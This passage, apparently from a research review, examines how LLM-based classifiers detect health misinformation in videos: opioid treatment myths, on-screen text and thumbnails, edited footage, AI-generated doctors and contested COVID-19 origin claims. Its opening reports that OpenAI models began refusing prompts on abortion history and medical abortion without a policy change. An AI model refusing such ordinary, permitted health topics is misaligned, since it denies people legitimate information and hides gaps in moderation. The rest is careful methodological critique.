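LLMs may also refuse prompts on their own. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI models had begun to refuse prompts on "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", although OpenAI had announced no policy change. An operator checking reproductive health videos would need to count refusals separately, because treating them as "no misinformation found" would hide false negatives.

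### Results from newer models

Apparently no one has published a test of a 2026 model on these pregnancy videos. All four LLMs in the main comparison date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may score higher than the 84.2% from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found a failure rate of about 60% across the models it tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But it measured how well models answer questions, and a model that answers incompletely may still recognise a false claim in a video.

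Newer models still do better on individual claims than on whole videos in another task. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited real footage to tell false stories, none of them about health, and let models search the web for the originals. GPT-5.5 identified 61% of the individual falsehoods but found every falsehood in a video only 43% of the time. Three people with video-editing experience scored 58% and 37% on a subset.

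That test was strict because each video had three to five falsehoods and missing one counted as failure. GPT-5.5 would have fully explained only about 14% of videos with four falsehoods if its errors had been independent. Its errors must have been concentrated in certain videos. Errors may also be concentrated in certain health videos, in which case the calculation for three passages overstates how quickly errors add up.

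Balloli and colleagues have released the labelled passages and their collection code. Anyone can use the passages to test a current model on single claims. The video-level test also requires the full transcripts, and some of the TikTok videos may no longer be online.

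## Sorting opioid treatment myths with a small and a large model

*MythTriage* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) checks videos for eight false claims about opioid use disorder, the medical name for addiction to drugs such as heroin and fentanyl. Each claim needs its own verdict, and each verdict from an LLM costs money. To reduce that cost, a small model labels most videos and passes only those it labels with low confidence to GPT-4o.

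Doctors often treat opioid use disorder with methadone or buprenorphine (the main ingredient of Suboxone). Both are opioids, but a prescribed daily dose holds off withdrawal and craving. ElSherief, Sumner and colleagues (2024) note in *Identification of Myths and Misinformation About Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder* that medication reduces opioid use and overdose deaths, yet only about 11% of Americans with the disorder received it in 2020. A video that discourages people from taking these medicines can therefore do serious harm.

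### Eight myths and 310 videos

Five of the eight myths came from ElSherief's team and three from clinical sources. The last concerns kratom, a plant-based drug.

| Myth | Videos supporting it | Videos opposing it | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication merely replaces one drug with another | 70 | 94 | 0.78 |
| Addiction is self-imposed, not a treatable disease | 61 | 118 | 0.69 |
| The goal of treatment is abstinence from all opioids | 79 | 92 | 0.73 |
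| Only certain kinds of people are vulnerable | 16 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Physical dependence is the same as addiction | 42 | 60 | 0.77 |
| Detoxification ("cold turkey") is effective | 69 | 97 | 0.67 |
| Patients should take medication only briefly | 66 | 59 | 0.69 |
| Kratom is a safe, non-addictive alternative | 19 | 9 | 0.81 |

The team ran 73 YouTube searches, such as "suboxone withdrawal" and "kratom tea", and sorted the results in four ways. The 2,893 results contained 1,776 different videos. Six clinical researchers, one of them an undergraduate, labelled whether each of 310 of these videos supported each myth, opposed it or did neither. Most videos had two annotators, whose overall agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76. The paper's first author settled the disagreements.

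### A small model trained on GPT-4o's answers

Ten LLMs from 2024 received each video's title, description, transcript and tags, with a prompt about one myth at a time. GPT-4o did best on every myth when the prompt included five worked examples. The smallest model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, never scored above 0.55.

There were too few expert labels to both fine-tune and test a classifier. Jung and colleagues therefore used distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. GPT-4o labelled the other 1,466 videos, and the team fine-tuned one DeBERTa model per myth on 1,173 of them. The remaining 293 were a validation set for choosing settings. GPT-4o had labelled that set too, so validation scores measure how well the small model agrees with GPT-4o, whose labels may differ from a clinician's.

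### Two rules for passing a video on

Under the probability rule, the video goes to GPT-4o if the probability that DeBERTa gives its chosen label is below a threshold. The team chose a threshold for each myth by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the validation set. Under the class rule, the video goes to GPT-4o if the small model's answer belongs to a class on which it did badly in validation, with an F1 below 0.8. Either condition is enough:

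pass on if p(k) < τ or F1(k) < 0.8

Here k is the label the small model chose, p(k) its probability, F1(k) the validation score for that label and τ the threshold.

In an invented video called "Three years on Suboxone", the speaker says, "If I skip a day I get sick, so I'm still an addict." The speaker treats withdrawal as proof of addiction, so the video supports the dependence myth. Suppose τ is 0.70 and the small model's validation F1 is 0.97 for "neither", 0.66 for "opposes" and 0.50 for "supports".

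| Small model's answer | Probability | Probability rule | Class rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 0.52 | Pass on | Pass on | GPT-4o decides |
| Supports | 0.91 | Keep | Pass on | GPT-4o decides |
| Neither | 0.55 | Pass on | Keep | GPT-4o decides |
| Neither | 0.95 | Keep | Keep | The wrong label stands |

The team also tried two other measures of uncertainty on the first myth. Both matched GPT-4o's score, but only by sending 90% of the videos to the large model.

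### Scores by myth

The scores are macro F1 on 305 of the expert-labelled videos, without the five that served as examples in the prompt.

| Myth | GPT-4o | DeBERTa | Combination | Share passed to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one drug with another | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 60% |
| Self-imposed | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 57% |
| Abstinence as the goal | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 67% |
| Only certain people | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 31% |
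| Dependence is addiction | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 28% |
| Detoxification | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 52% |
| Brief medication | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Kratom | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 5% |

The small model and GPT-4o together scored higher than the small model alone on every myth, though GPT-4o supplied 43% of the combined system's labels on average. Small differences on the rarer myths are weak evidence. For example, only nine videos opposed the kratom myth, so one changed answer could move that score by about 0.02.

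### Why the dependence myth was hard

Physical dependence means the body has adapted to a drug and reacts badly without it. Addiction involves craving and continued use despite harm. *DSM 5 Opioid Use Disorder Diagnostic Criteria* (2019), a summary of the American psychiatric manual, has a category for patients on methadone or buprenorphine whose use of that medicine meets none of the criteria for opioid use disorder except tolerance or withdrawal. Such a patient is dependent on the medicine but not addicted to it. An earlier edition of the manual used "dependence" to mean addiction, so many older texts treat the two words as synonyms.

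The clinical researchers handled the distinction well, with the third-highest agreement of the eight myths. The ten LLMs initially handled it poorly, and none scored above 0.63 without examples. Five examples raised GPT-4o's score from 0.57 to 0.82, its largest gain on any myth. The examples may have taught it the medical distinction, or only that the experts counted even faint hints as support. In one video that supports the myth, the speaker says, "I don't think my brain differentiates" between Suboxone, methadone and heroin, and the quoted passage mentions neither dependence nor addiction.

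A shortage of examples is a weaker explanation for the small model's score of 0.60 on the dependence myth. The model scored 0.78 on kratom, even though far fewer test videos took a side on it. It also scored 0.74 on the brief-medication myth, which is a closer comparison. Going by the shares in the search results, GPT-4o's training labels included roughly 50 videos supporting the dependence myth and 135 opposing it, and about 60 supporting the brief-medication myth and 135 opposing it.

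Poor training labels may have contributed to the gap, but they do not fully explain it either, because GPT-4o labelled 88.9% of the test videos correctly on both of those myths. On dependence, the small model's score fell from 0.71 against GPT-4o's labels in validation to 0.60 against the experts' labels in the test. This was the largest such drop, but some of it may have come from the test videos, which probably took sides more often than the validation videos did. Comparing the small model's labels with GPT-4o's on the test videos would show how much of the drop came from the training labels.

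A third possibility is that the small model never received the relevant words. SocialCompUW's *MythTriage*, the team's Hugging Face page for this model, specifies the same 1,024-token limit as in the COVID-19 audit, and the speech in an average video from the search results ran to about 1,400 tokens. Text past the limit is cut off for every myth, however, so this would explain the weak result only if remarks about dependence tend to come later in a video.

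The myth's indirect wording seems the most likely main cause, since examples helped so much. But it doesn't explain why passing videos to GPT-4o helped so little. On the "only certain people" myth, the small model started from almost the same score (0.62), and combining it with GPT-4o raised the score to 0.76.

The difference probably comes from the direction of the small model's errors. Experts labelled 21% of videos as supporting or opposing "only certain people", while the class rule sent 30% to GPT-4o. If the rule sent every video that the small model labelled as supporting or opposing, the small model was using those labels too often, and GPT-4o could correct it. On dependence, experts gave 33% of videos one of those labels, but the rule sent only 23%. The small model was apparently answering "neither" too often, and it had seemed to handle that class well in validation.

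The probability rule should catch such errors, but it raised the share of videos passed to GPT-4o to only 28%, or about 85 videos. Roughly 100 test videos took a side, so at least ten of them never reached GPT-4o. As in the invented video's last row, the small model was wrong but confident about these, so neither rule applied.

Newer models can have the same fault. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested three pairs of small and large models on 2,100 judgements of students' mathematical explanations and had each small model state its confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time. Passing its doubtful cases to Claude Opus 4.6 nearly matched using Opus alone (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.82) at 76% lower cost. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported almost the same confidence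 every time, and no confidence threshold could close the gap with its larger partner.

An operator could look for confident errors by sending GPT-4o a random sample of the videos that the small model keeps. Checking a few hundred of the small model's "neither" answers per myth would give a rough estimate of how many videos it misses.

### Abstinence as the goal of treatment

The abstinence myth is partly a judgement about what treatment is for. Trials can show whether methadone prevents deaths, but not whether a patient ought to want a life without it. One of the paper's examples of support for the myth combines a wish, "I don't want to be stuck on [methadone] forever", with a claim that the evidence contradicts, that methadone is "not really going to help you".

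Professionals do not all have the same goal. CenterWatch's *FDA Encourages Use of New Endpoints in Trials of Opioid Abuse Treatments* (2020) reports that drug trials typically measure success by a change in drug use, particularly abstinence, and that the US regulator wanted them to also count outcomes such as deaths. In *A qualitative exploration of health care workers' approaches to relational harm reduction* (2024), seven of the health care workers interviewed (30%) described harm reduction, which aims to make drug use less dangerous, as a step toward abstinence.

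The word "abstinence" also has two meanings. In *Change in substance use among patients in opioid maintenance treatment* (2024), 31% of patients reported abstinence from drugs and alcohol a year into the study, which referred to what they used on top of their treatment. A speaker who calls abstinence the goal may mean giving up heroin while staying on methadone, and that view does not support the myth.

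GPT-4o and the combination both scored 0.86 here, so they could reproduce the experts' labels well, but matching those labels does not make a patient's goal of stopping medication a factual error. The prompt's instruction to count "subtle undertones and implications" as support makes GPT-4o more likely to flag patients who are only describing their own hopes. A moderator would do better with two labels, one for false claims about whether medication works and another for opinions about when to stop taking it.

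### GPT-4o's part in its own test

Expert time was scarce, so the team wanted test videos that were likely to contain myths. GPT-4o assigned every video a preliminary label, and the researchers sampled evenly across the labels. Choosing test videos this way can make GPT-4o look better than it is.

Suppose a model correctly identifies 300 videos as supporting a myth but labels 1,000 others neutral, 100 of which also support one. Its recall is 300 / 400, or 75%. A random sample of 75 videos from each group would contain 75 it caught and about seven or eight it missed, for an apparent recall of 91%. Weighting each sampled video by the number of videos it represents would correct this, but the published scores are unweighted.

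The team trained 27 versions of the small model for each myth. It used validation scores to choose the settings but picked the final model by its score on the test videos, so the small model's published scores are probably a little high.

Newer LLMs may well do better on these myths, but the closest recent test covers an easier task. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026), four LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accurately separated posts about opioids from unrelated ones, which is only a first step towards recognising a myth about opioids.

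### The cost of 1.3 million labels

The team then collected YouTube's recommendations, starting from the search results and following the top four suggestions through five levels. This produced 164,085 different videos and, with eight myths, about 1.3 million labels. A GPT-4o prompt averaged 6,067 tokens and its answer 144, so at 2025 prices one label cost

6,067 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 + 144 × $10 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0166

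Labelling everything with GPT-4o would have cost about $21,800. The combination left 70,777 labels (5.4%) to GPT-4o, which cost $1,175, and computing time for the small models cost $107, for a total of about $1,282. This total leaves out GPT-4o's labels for the training videos, which would add about $195 at the same price. With those included, the combination still saves about 93%.

The saving is that large because most of the recommended videos had nothing to do with opioids, and the small model could label them as unrelated with high confidence. On a collection like the test set, where GPT-4o assigned 43% of the labels, the saving could not exceed 57%.

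GPT-4o mini's list price was 6% of GPT-4o's, so it could have produced all 1.3 million labels for about $1,300, roughly what the combination cost. The combination was the better choice because it scored higher on all eight myths, although the gap on dependence was only 0.01.

The team checked its labels on 100 random videos from the large collection and found accuracies of 97% to 100%. But nearly all of these videos were "neither" (99 of the 100 for kratom), which makes high accuracy easy to reach. The check shows that the combination rarely raises false alarms on unrelated videos but provides little evidence about how many myths it misses.

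### Myths in the search results

Overall, nearly 20% of the search results supported at least one myth, 30% opposed one, and about half did neither. These figures come from labels by GPT-4o and the experts, so the small model's errors do not affect them. Results for kratom searches leaned most clearly towards myths, with 36% supporting them and 22% opposing them. For methadone searches, the same share supported myths but 40% opposed them.

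GPT-4o could raise a false alarm on any of eight myths for each video counted in the overall figure. If the errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per myth could wrongly flag up to 7.7% of harmless videos, though missed myths would lower the overall figure. The 20% is also an average across four ways of sorting. Under YouTube's default order, the results leaned against every myth.

The small and large models together labelled 4.9% of first-level recommendations as supporting a myth, compared with 0.3% at the fifth level. When the starting video supported a myth, 12.7% of its first-level recommendations did too. These shares are too low if the small model missed as many videos here as it did on dependence.

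## Images, on-screen text and presenters that a transcript leaves out

The opioid detectors received no images, so they could not use anything that appeared only on screen. Some short videos present nearly all their information this way. For example, a twenty-second clip called "Try this!" might show someone crushing garlic into a glass of water while music plays and a caption reads "COVID gone in 2 days". A speech recogniser would return nothing useful, so the detector would not receive the false claim.

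Software can recover on-screen captions through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in an image into machine-readable characters. Other visible evidence is harder to put into words. A chart can exaggerate a small effect, and a white coat can suggest medical training that the speaker never claims aloud. An editor can also cut the middle out of an interview without the transcript showing that anything is missing.

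La Rocca and colleagues reviewed a sample of their detectors' errors on conspiracy videos and found that some videos had no transcript and relied on text shown on screen. The models had not received this text as input, and the people who labelled the videos had not seen it.

### When the misleading words are outside the video

A video's meaning can also depend on the post that links to it. *Cross-Platform Multimodal Misinformation* (Micallef, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) studied posts that linked to YouTube videos about 5G and COVID-19. Two researchers labelled 1,000 posts from each of three platforms, first using the post's text alone and then using the linked video as well.

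| Platform | Misinformation, judging by the post alone | Misinformation, judging by post and video |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 43.5% | 48.3% |
| Facebook | 37.4% | 59.5% |
| Reddit | 23.9% | 27.3% |

The total rose from 1,048 to 1,351, so at least 303 of the misleading pairs (22%) had a post that looked acceptable by itself.

A post can also mislead by using a video out of context. One Facebook post linked to an explainer called "What is the Fourth Industrial Revolution?" and claimed that COVID-19 was preparing people for a "New World Order". The researchers found no known false claim in the video, so a detector given only its transcript would rightly pass it but miss the post's misleading use of it. About 14% of misinformation posts used a video out of context, compared with 4% of posts that countered misinformation.

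The best classifier used the post's text with the video's title and transcript, and its F1 was above 0.74. An older classifier that used only the post scored 0.49 on the tweets. That gap overstates the value of the video's text, because the older classifier was trained on different tweets. Models trained on the new collection scored up to 0.77 even when labelling only the post, a task for which the video should hardly matter. The experiment used no images, so it supports giving a detector more context but doesn't show whether images would help.

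### On-screen text

In *Supporters and Skeptics*, Nguyen, Jain and colleagues (2024) gave their detectors on-screen text as well as speech. They collected 639 YouTube Shorts about mental health and 100 short videos from BitChute. Three mental health professionals watched each video in full and marked it as misinformation if it was wrong about treatments, contradicted medical consensus on matters such as symptoms, or discouraged evidence-based treatment. By majority vote, they labelled 84 of the YouTube videos and 36 of the BitChute videos as misinformation. Their agreement was high, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.76.

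Whisper transcribed the speech, a Google tool extracted text from the frames, and each model received both along with the title. On the YouTube videos, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 did best, with a precision of 0.745 and a recall of 0.781 when the prompt included five worked examples.

These figures appear to be averages over misinformation and the much larger class of acceptable videos, so they overstate how well the detector performed. For misinformation alone, the F1 was 0.59. Together, the three figures imply that GPT-4 caught about 54 of the 84 misinformation videos (64%) and wrongly flagged about 45 others, so slightly more than half of its flags were correct.

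On BitChute, GPT-4 had a precision and recall of 0.674, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored higher, with a macro F1 of 0.79. But RoBERTa was tested on only about 20 BitChute videos, and on YouTube the same type of model labelled every test video as acceptable.

Nguyen and colleagues did not run the models without the on-screen text, so the results do not show whether it helped. Many short videos display captions of their own speech, and for these OCR mostly repeats the transcript. But on-screen text could make a large difference for clips like the silent garlic video. It would be useful to test one model with and without the on-screen text and report results for videos with little speech separately.

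### Thumbnails and frames

To test whether seeing a video's thumbnail helps, La Rocca and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 Vision, a multimodal model with 11 billion parameters, the thumbnail along with the text the other models received. They gave each model two prompts, a short one and a longer one that defined "conspiracy theory".

| Model and input | Precision, short prompt | Recall, short prompt | Precision, with definition | Recall, with definition |
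|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 0.559 | 0.859 | 0.518 | 0.914 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, text | 0.567 | 0.920 | 0.618 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision, text and thumbnail | 0.425 | 0.649 | 0.396 | 0.949 |

A program that flagged every video would have a precision of 0.357 and a recall of 1. The multimodal model came close to this, flagging about 85% of the videos when the prompt included the definition. A fine-tuned, text-only RoBERTa had the highest precision (0.695) but a recall of 0.633.

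La Rocca and colleagues conclude that thumbnails add little and may even distract the model. They point out that many conspiracy videos just show a person talking to the camera. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the thumbnail from the differences between the models, because they didn't run Llama 3.2 Vision without the thumbnail.

Adding images was also unlikely to improve a model's score, because the labellers had only the title, description, tags and first 1,000 characters of the transcript. If a conspiracy theory appeared only in a video's images, they would have labelled the video as free of conspiracy, and a model that detected the theory would have been scored as wrong.

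In 2021, Shang and colleagues introduced TikTec, which combines words, images and sound to detect COVID-19 misinformation on TikTok. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares TikTec with newer systems on two collections of short news videos, FakeSV and FakeTT, but does not include MultiTec, TikTec's 2025 successor.

| System | Accuracy, FakeSV | Accuracy, FakeTT |
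|---|---|---|
| TikTec | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 72% |
| Luo and colleagues' system | 86% | 87% |
| Always answering with the larger class | 56% | 67% |

TikTec's precision and recall were both 0.73 on FakeSV, and 0.66 and 0.68 respectively on FakeTT. Its accuracy on FakeTT was no better than that of a program that called every video real, although it caught some of the fakes. Both collections consist of general news, so these results are weak evidence of how well TikTec works on COVID-19 videos. DeepSeek-V3, which accepts only text, did slightly better than GPT-4o, which can process images. The models differ in many other ways, but this result does not suggest that access to images was decisive.

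The newest system starts by choosing which frames to use. It measures how similar each frame is to the next, both in appearance and in on-screen text:

s = α × visual similarity + (1 − α) × text similarity

The weight α sets how much appearance counts. The system then picks frames where s changes most, so that it does not miss a brief caption over a nearly unchanged picture. One LLM looks for contradictions between the words and the images, another searches the web for evidence, and a small trained model combines their answers.

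Removing the web search lowered accuracy by about six percentage points on each collection. Removing the frame selection lowered it by about three points, and removing the LLM that looks for contradictions lowered it by about three on FakeSV and four on FakeTT. Outside evidence therefore seems to have mattered more than a closer look at the video. None of the reported variants removed all the images, so their total contribution is unknown.

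Part of the high score may also be specific to these collections. On 95 FakeSV videos, the small model overrode a "real" label from both LLMs, and it was correct in 65 cases. Luo and colleagues chose a trained model partly because it can learn patterns specific to a dataset, but those patterns may not exist in other videos.

### What makes a presenter look credible

In *Visual Authority and the Rhetoric of Health Misinformation*, Zarei, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied how health videos gain trust, using 152 videos from YouTube, TikTok and Instagram with a focus on nutrition and supplements. They started with influencers named in a 2021 report on leading spreaders of vaccine misinformation, then added platform-recommended health advice videos from accounts with more than 100,000 followers.

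A multimodal model recorded 26 features of each video from its transcript and a selection of frames. The features covered signs of authority, the presenter's appearance, persuasive techniques, and attempts to sell something or gain subscribers. The researchers checked 30 videos by hand and report strong agreement with the model, but give no figure for it.

| Feature | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| Medical jargon | 89% |
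| Claimed professional title | 55% |
| References to studies | 51% |
| Products or links promoted | 47% |
| Slides or whiteboard | 40% |
| Medical charts or diagrams | 38% |
| Language of fear or urgency | 37% |
| Books or certificates on display | 22% |
| White lab coat | 5% |

The white coat, the most familiar sign of medical authority, appeared in only about seven videos, and one video was set in a clinic. Presenters more often relied on jargon, titles and references, which a transcript usually includes, though it would omit charts, slides and certificates.

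Videos that referred to studies were more likely than others to use fear or urgency (51% versus 22%) and to promote a product or link (56% versus 37%). A detector that treated such references as a sign of reliability could therefore be misled.

Treating these features as signs of misinformation would be just as risky. Zarei and colleagues did not label the advice as true or false, and their sample began with people known for spreading falsehoods. A university hospital's video might also include a chart, several references and a doctor with a title. As with persuasive wording, only a comparison of accurate and inaccurate videos on the same topics could show whether these features help a detector.

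### Real footage with a false story

Edited footage is a separate problem because every frame may be genuine. EVID-Bench, a June 2026 test by Yu and colleagues, has models search the web for the original footage behind an edited video. GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models on its 222 videos, finding 61% of the individual falsehoods and fully explaining 43% of the videos. The other eight found 47% to 58% of the falsehoods and fully explained 26% to 39% of the videos.

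GPT-5.5's results depended heavily on the type of manipulation. Each range covers three variants.

| Manipulation | Falsehoods found | Videos fully explained |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated faces, objects or scenes added to real footage | 11–17% | 4–8% |
| One real video cut or reordered | 55–74% | 36–60% |
| Footage from several real videos combined | 82–99% | 52–87% |

Scores for AI-generated content are low partly because Yu and colleagues limited the test to videos in which neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro could spot the AI-generated material by looking. The models might recognise much more of the AI-generated video that people normally come across.

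Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged ten of 60 authentic videos (16.7%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrongly flagged three (5%). Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be high on a platform where few videos are manipulated. GPT-5.5 did better with 64 frames per video than with 128, because the extra frames could make it focus on minor differences.

The topic closest to health in the test is one that includes fitness videos. The test's task also differs from most health fact-checking. A model can expose an edited clip by finding the original footage, but it needs medical evidence to show that garlic water does not cure COVID-19.

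The test is most relevant to clips of real experts. Suppose a doctor says, "Some people think the vaccine is dangerous, and they're wrong," and an editor keeps only "the vaccine is dangerous". A detector that works from the transcript could flag the claim as false but would attribute it to the doctor. On videos with a crucial part removed, GPT-5.5 found 73% of the falsehoods and fully explained 60% of the videos.

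### AI-generated doctors

In July 2026, the Guardian reported on TikTok videos in which AI-generated doctors gave dubious health advice. Its figures came from Hallam, a British digital marketing agency. According to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, Hallam found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos. For certain searches, such as "health tips", 84% of the videos were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

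According to IT之家's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's article, Hallam analysed 1,198 videos. The sample consisted of the 50 most popular results for each of several searches, some on subjects such as personal finance. The most popular AI doctor and health videos averaged 2.5 million views. Some of the invented doctors claimed that deodorant or sleeping next to a phone could cause cancer, but Cancer Research UK rejected these claims.

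TikTok removed the videos that the Guardian sent it but disputed the findings, saying that they came from a marketing agency with commercial interests and did not accurately reflect the platform. Hallam's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent count. The figures also cover only popular results for selected searches rather than all health videos on TikTok. The 40% is the share of videos that contained AI-generated content, which may include accurate advice.

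Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified similar accounts on Facebook, where 232 profiles and pages with more than 81.5 million followers in total shared supposed health advice in English and Spanish. One claim was that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 cause "turbo cancers". This confirms that the problem extends beyond TikTok, but it does not confirm Hallam's percentages.

Whether a presenter is real and whether the advice is sound are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

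| Presenter | Sound advice | Unsound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Real | A doctor accurately explains a vaccine's side effects | An influencer says garlic water cures COVID-19 |
| AI-generated | An invented doctor recommends washing your hands | An invented doctor recommends cola mixed with onion for pain |

A transcript is often enough to judge the advice, because an invented doctor still has to say the false claim aloud or show it on screen, but it can't reveal that the doctor does not exist. Tools that detect AI-generated images and voices have the opposite limitation. 澎湃新闻's *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Spanish fact-checkers used three such tools on an Instagram account with more than 240,000 followers. The tools indicated that the presenter, "Sofía", was AI-generated, but they could not assess her claim that putting onion slices on the soles of the feet removes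 toxins.

Checking that the presenter exists may not be enough. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes deepfakes, or AI-made imitations, that show real academics promoting supplements. A search for the person's name and qualifications would find a real expert, even though that expert never said those words.

Sometimes the presenter's identity is part of the evidence for the advice. One AI-generated doctor on TikTok claimed to have recommended an anti-ageing product called "Hyalethinap Plus Pro Max" to patients for years. The Guardian found no sign that the product exists. A detector that had only the transcript could not check the doctor's claim. With evidence that the doctor was AI-generated, it could conclude that there had been no patients.

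## The lab-leak question and health guidance that changed

A detector can mark a claim as false only if someone has established what is true. Medical evidence shows that garlic water does not cure COVID-19, but the origin of the virus remains unsettled. The virus may have passed to people from animals, or it may have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first known cases. Claims about its origin are therefore contested, meaning that competent authorities disagree or have not reached a conclusion.

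### A separate label for origin videos

For their YouTube search audit, Jung and colleagues relied on a declassified US intelligence report that treated both hypotheses as plausible but rejected the claim that the virus was a biological weapon. (The paper dates the report to 2023, but the report's title matches that of an assessment the agencies declassified in October 2021.) The annotators gave a separate label to 228 videos that were mainly about the virus's origin, whether the speaker argued for a lab leak, debunked the idea or made fun of it. Videos that called the virus a deliberately engineered bioweapon counted as supporting misinformation.

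This distinction can depend on a few words. "The virus escaped from a lab in Wuhan" would get the origins label, but adding "where the army was building it as a weapon" would make it misinformation. If a detector's input limit cut off the transcript between the two phrases, the detector would have no way to choose the right label. The label definitions do not clearly place the intermediate claim that scientists engineered the virus for research and it escaped by accident.

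Two speakers could also make the same case for a lab leak and receive different labels if one of them uncritically used a term such as "China virus", which the annotators treated as misinformation. This may have affected the audit's search results, in which the two origin topics leaned furthest towards misinformation. On a scale from −1 to 1, "biological weapon" scored about 0.45 and "lab leak theory" about 0.28, even though origin videos themselves counted as zero. The searches for these topics included "CCP virus" and "Kungflu", which scored as high as 0.92 and 0.78 under some sort orders, so the topic scores may partly measure hostile vocabulary rather than false claims about the origin.

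### What the merged label hides

When the team reduced its five labels to three by merging the origin, neutral and irrelevant videos into "neither", its best accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.85. Some of that gain came from easier scoring, because confusing a neutral video with an irrelevant one no longer counted as an error.

If both scores came from the same 273 test videos, the five-label model made about 79 errors and the three-label model about 41. Roughly 107 of those videos would belong to the merged classes. If the five-label model had mistaken 38 of them for another of the merged classes, merging alone would explain the improvement. The two scores may also come from different kinds of model, so the 14-point gap does not measure how hard origin videos were to recognise.

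The merged label covers a report on overcrowded Chinese hospitals, one about a dengue infection in a North Carolina laboratory, and an explainer on why the United States was reconsidering the lab-leak theory. A moderator could not use the classifier to pick out the third video and add background information or send it to a specialist. If investigators ever settle where the virus came from, someone will have to find the videos about its origin again.

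Going back to five labels would only partly solve this problem, because the origins label does not record which side a speaker took. A stance label for the lab-leak hypothesis would record that without requiring anyone to decide whether the hypothesis is true. Merging the labels was reasonable for the audit, since its aim was to measure support for known falsehoods.

### Three ways to count origin videos

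Jung and colleagues checked whether their treatment of origin videos had produced the main difference between the countries. They repeated the comparison of the top 10 results twice, first removing the origin videos and then counting them as misinformation.

| Treatment of origin videos | Effect size | How often a South African score beat an American one |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as "neither" (main result) | 0.49 | 79% |
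| Removed | 0.57 | 83% |
| Counted as misinformation | 0.37 | 72% |

The last column is calculated from the effect sizes. With 30 scores per country, the share of pairs in which the South African score is higher is about 0.5 + 0.58 × effect size. If the countries did not differ, the share would be 50%.

South African bots received significantly more misinformation than American bots under all three treatments, so that finding does not depend on the lab-leak question. But the gap was smallest when origin videos counted as misinformation, perhaps because such videos were more common or ranked higher in the American results.

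The final classifier had no label for videos about the virus's origin, so it could not identify them among the thousands it labelled. Unless the researchers found those videos by hand, their check changed the treatment of only the origin videos that people had labelled.

They also did not recalculate the share of top-10 results that supported misinformation, which was 31.55%. Origin videos made up 21% of the hand-labelled "neither" class. If they made up the same share of "neither" videos in the top 10 results, counting them as misinformation would raise the figure to about 38%. The choice of how to label origin videos could therefore change the result more than the classifier's errors, which by the earlier estimate put the true share between 29% and 33%.

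### Changing answers about the origin

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped removing them on 26 May, citing continuing investigations and advice from public health experts. Both dates come from updates to a company post, Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020). Cyprus Mail (2021) reported that the reversal came as President Biden ordered US officials to look for answers about the virus's origin.

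The company had stopped treating the question as settled, but it did not say the claim was true. A post calling the virus man-made broke the rules in April and complied with them in June, although nobody had proved or disproved the claim in between. A detector trained on posts removed that spring would have learned to flag the claim and would have kept flagging it after the rule changed.

The claim that the virus was man-made differs from the claim that it leaked from a lab, since a natural virus kept for research could also escape. Detectors that use one label for both would wrongly apply any ruling on whether the virus was man-made to the claim that it leaked.

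Official assessments since then have differed. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. According to press reports, it based this judgement on a new analysis rather than new intelligence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not provided.

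The US government's public position is much firmer than either assessment. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page from April of that year, is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". It replaced a federal site that had offered information on vaccines, tests and treatment. In July 2026 the White House accused Anthony Fauci, a former chief medical adviser to the president, of pushing a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). Even if he did, that would not show where the virus came from.

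### YouTube's rules and the creators it banned

YouTube extended its COVID-19 rules to vaccine claims on 14 October 2020 and introduced rules for vaccines in general on 29 September 2021, according to its log of policy changes. It ended several COVID-19 rules in 2023 and later retired the rest. Deseret News (2025) puts the end of the separate COVID-19 policies at December 2024, while the log records the change in March 2025. A researcher who needs an exact date for a label should therefore record which source they used.

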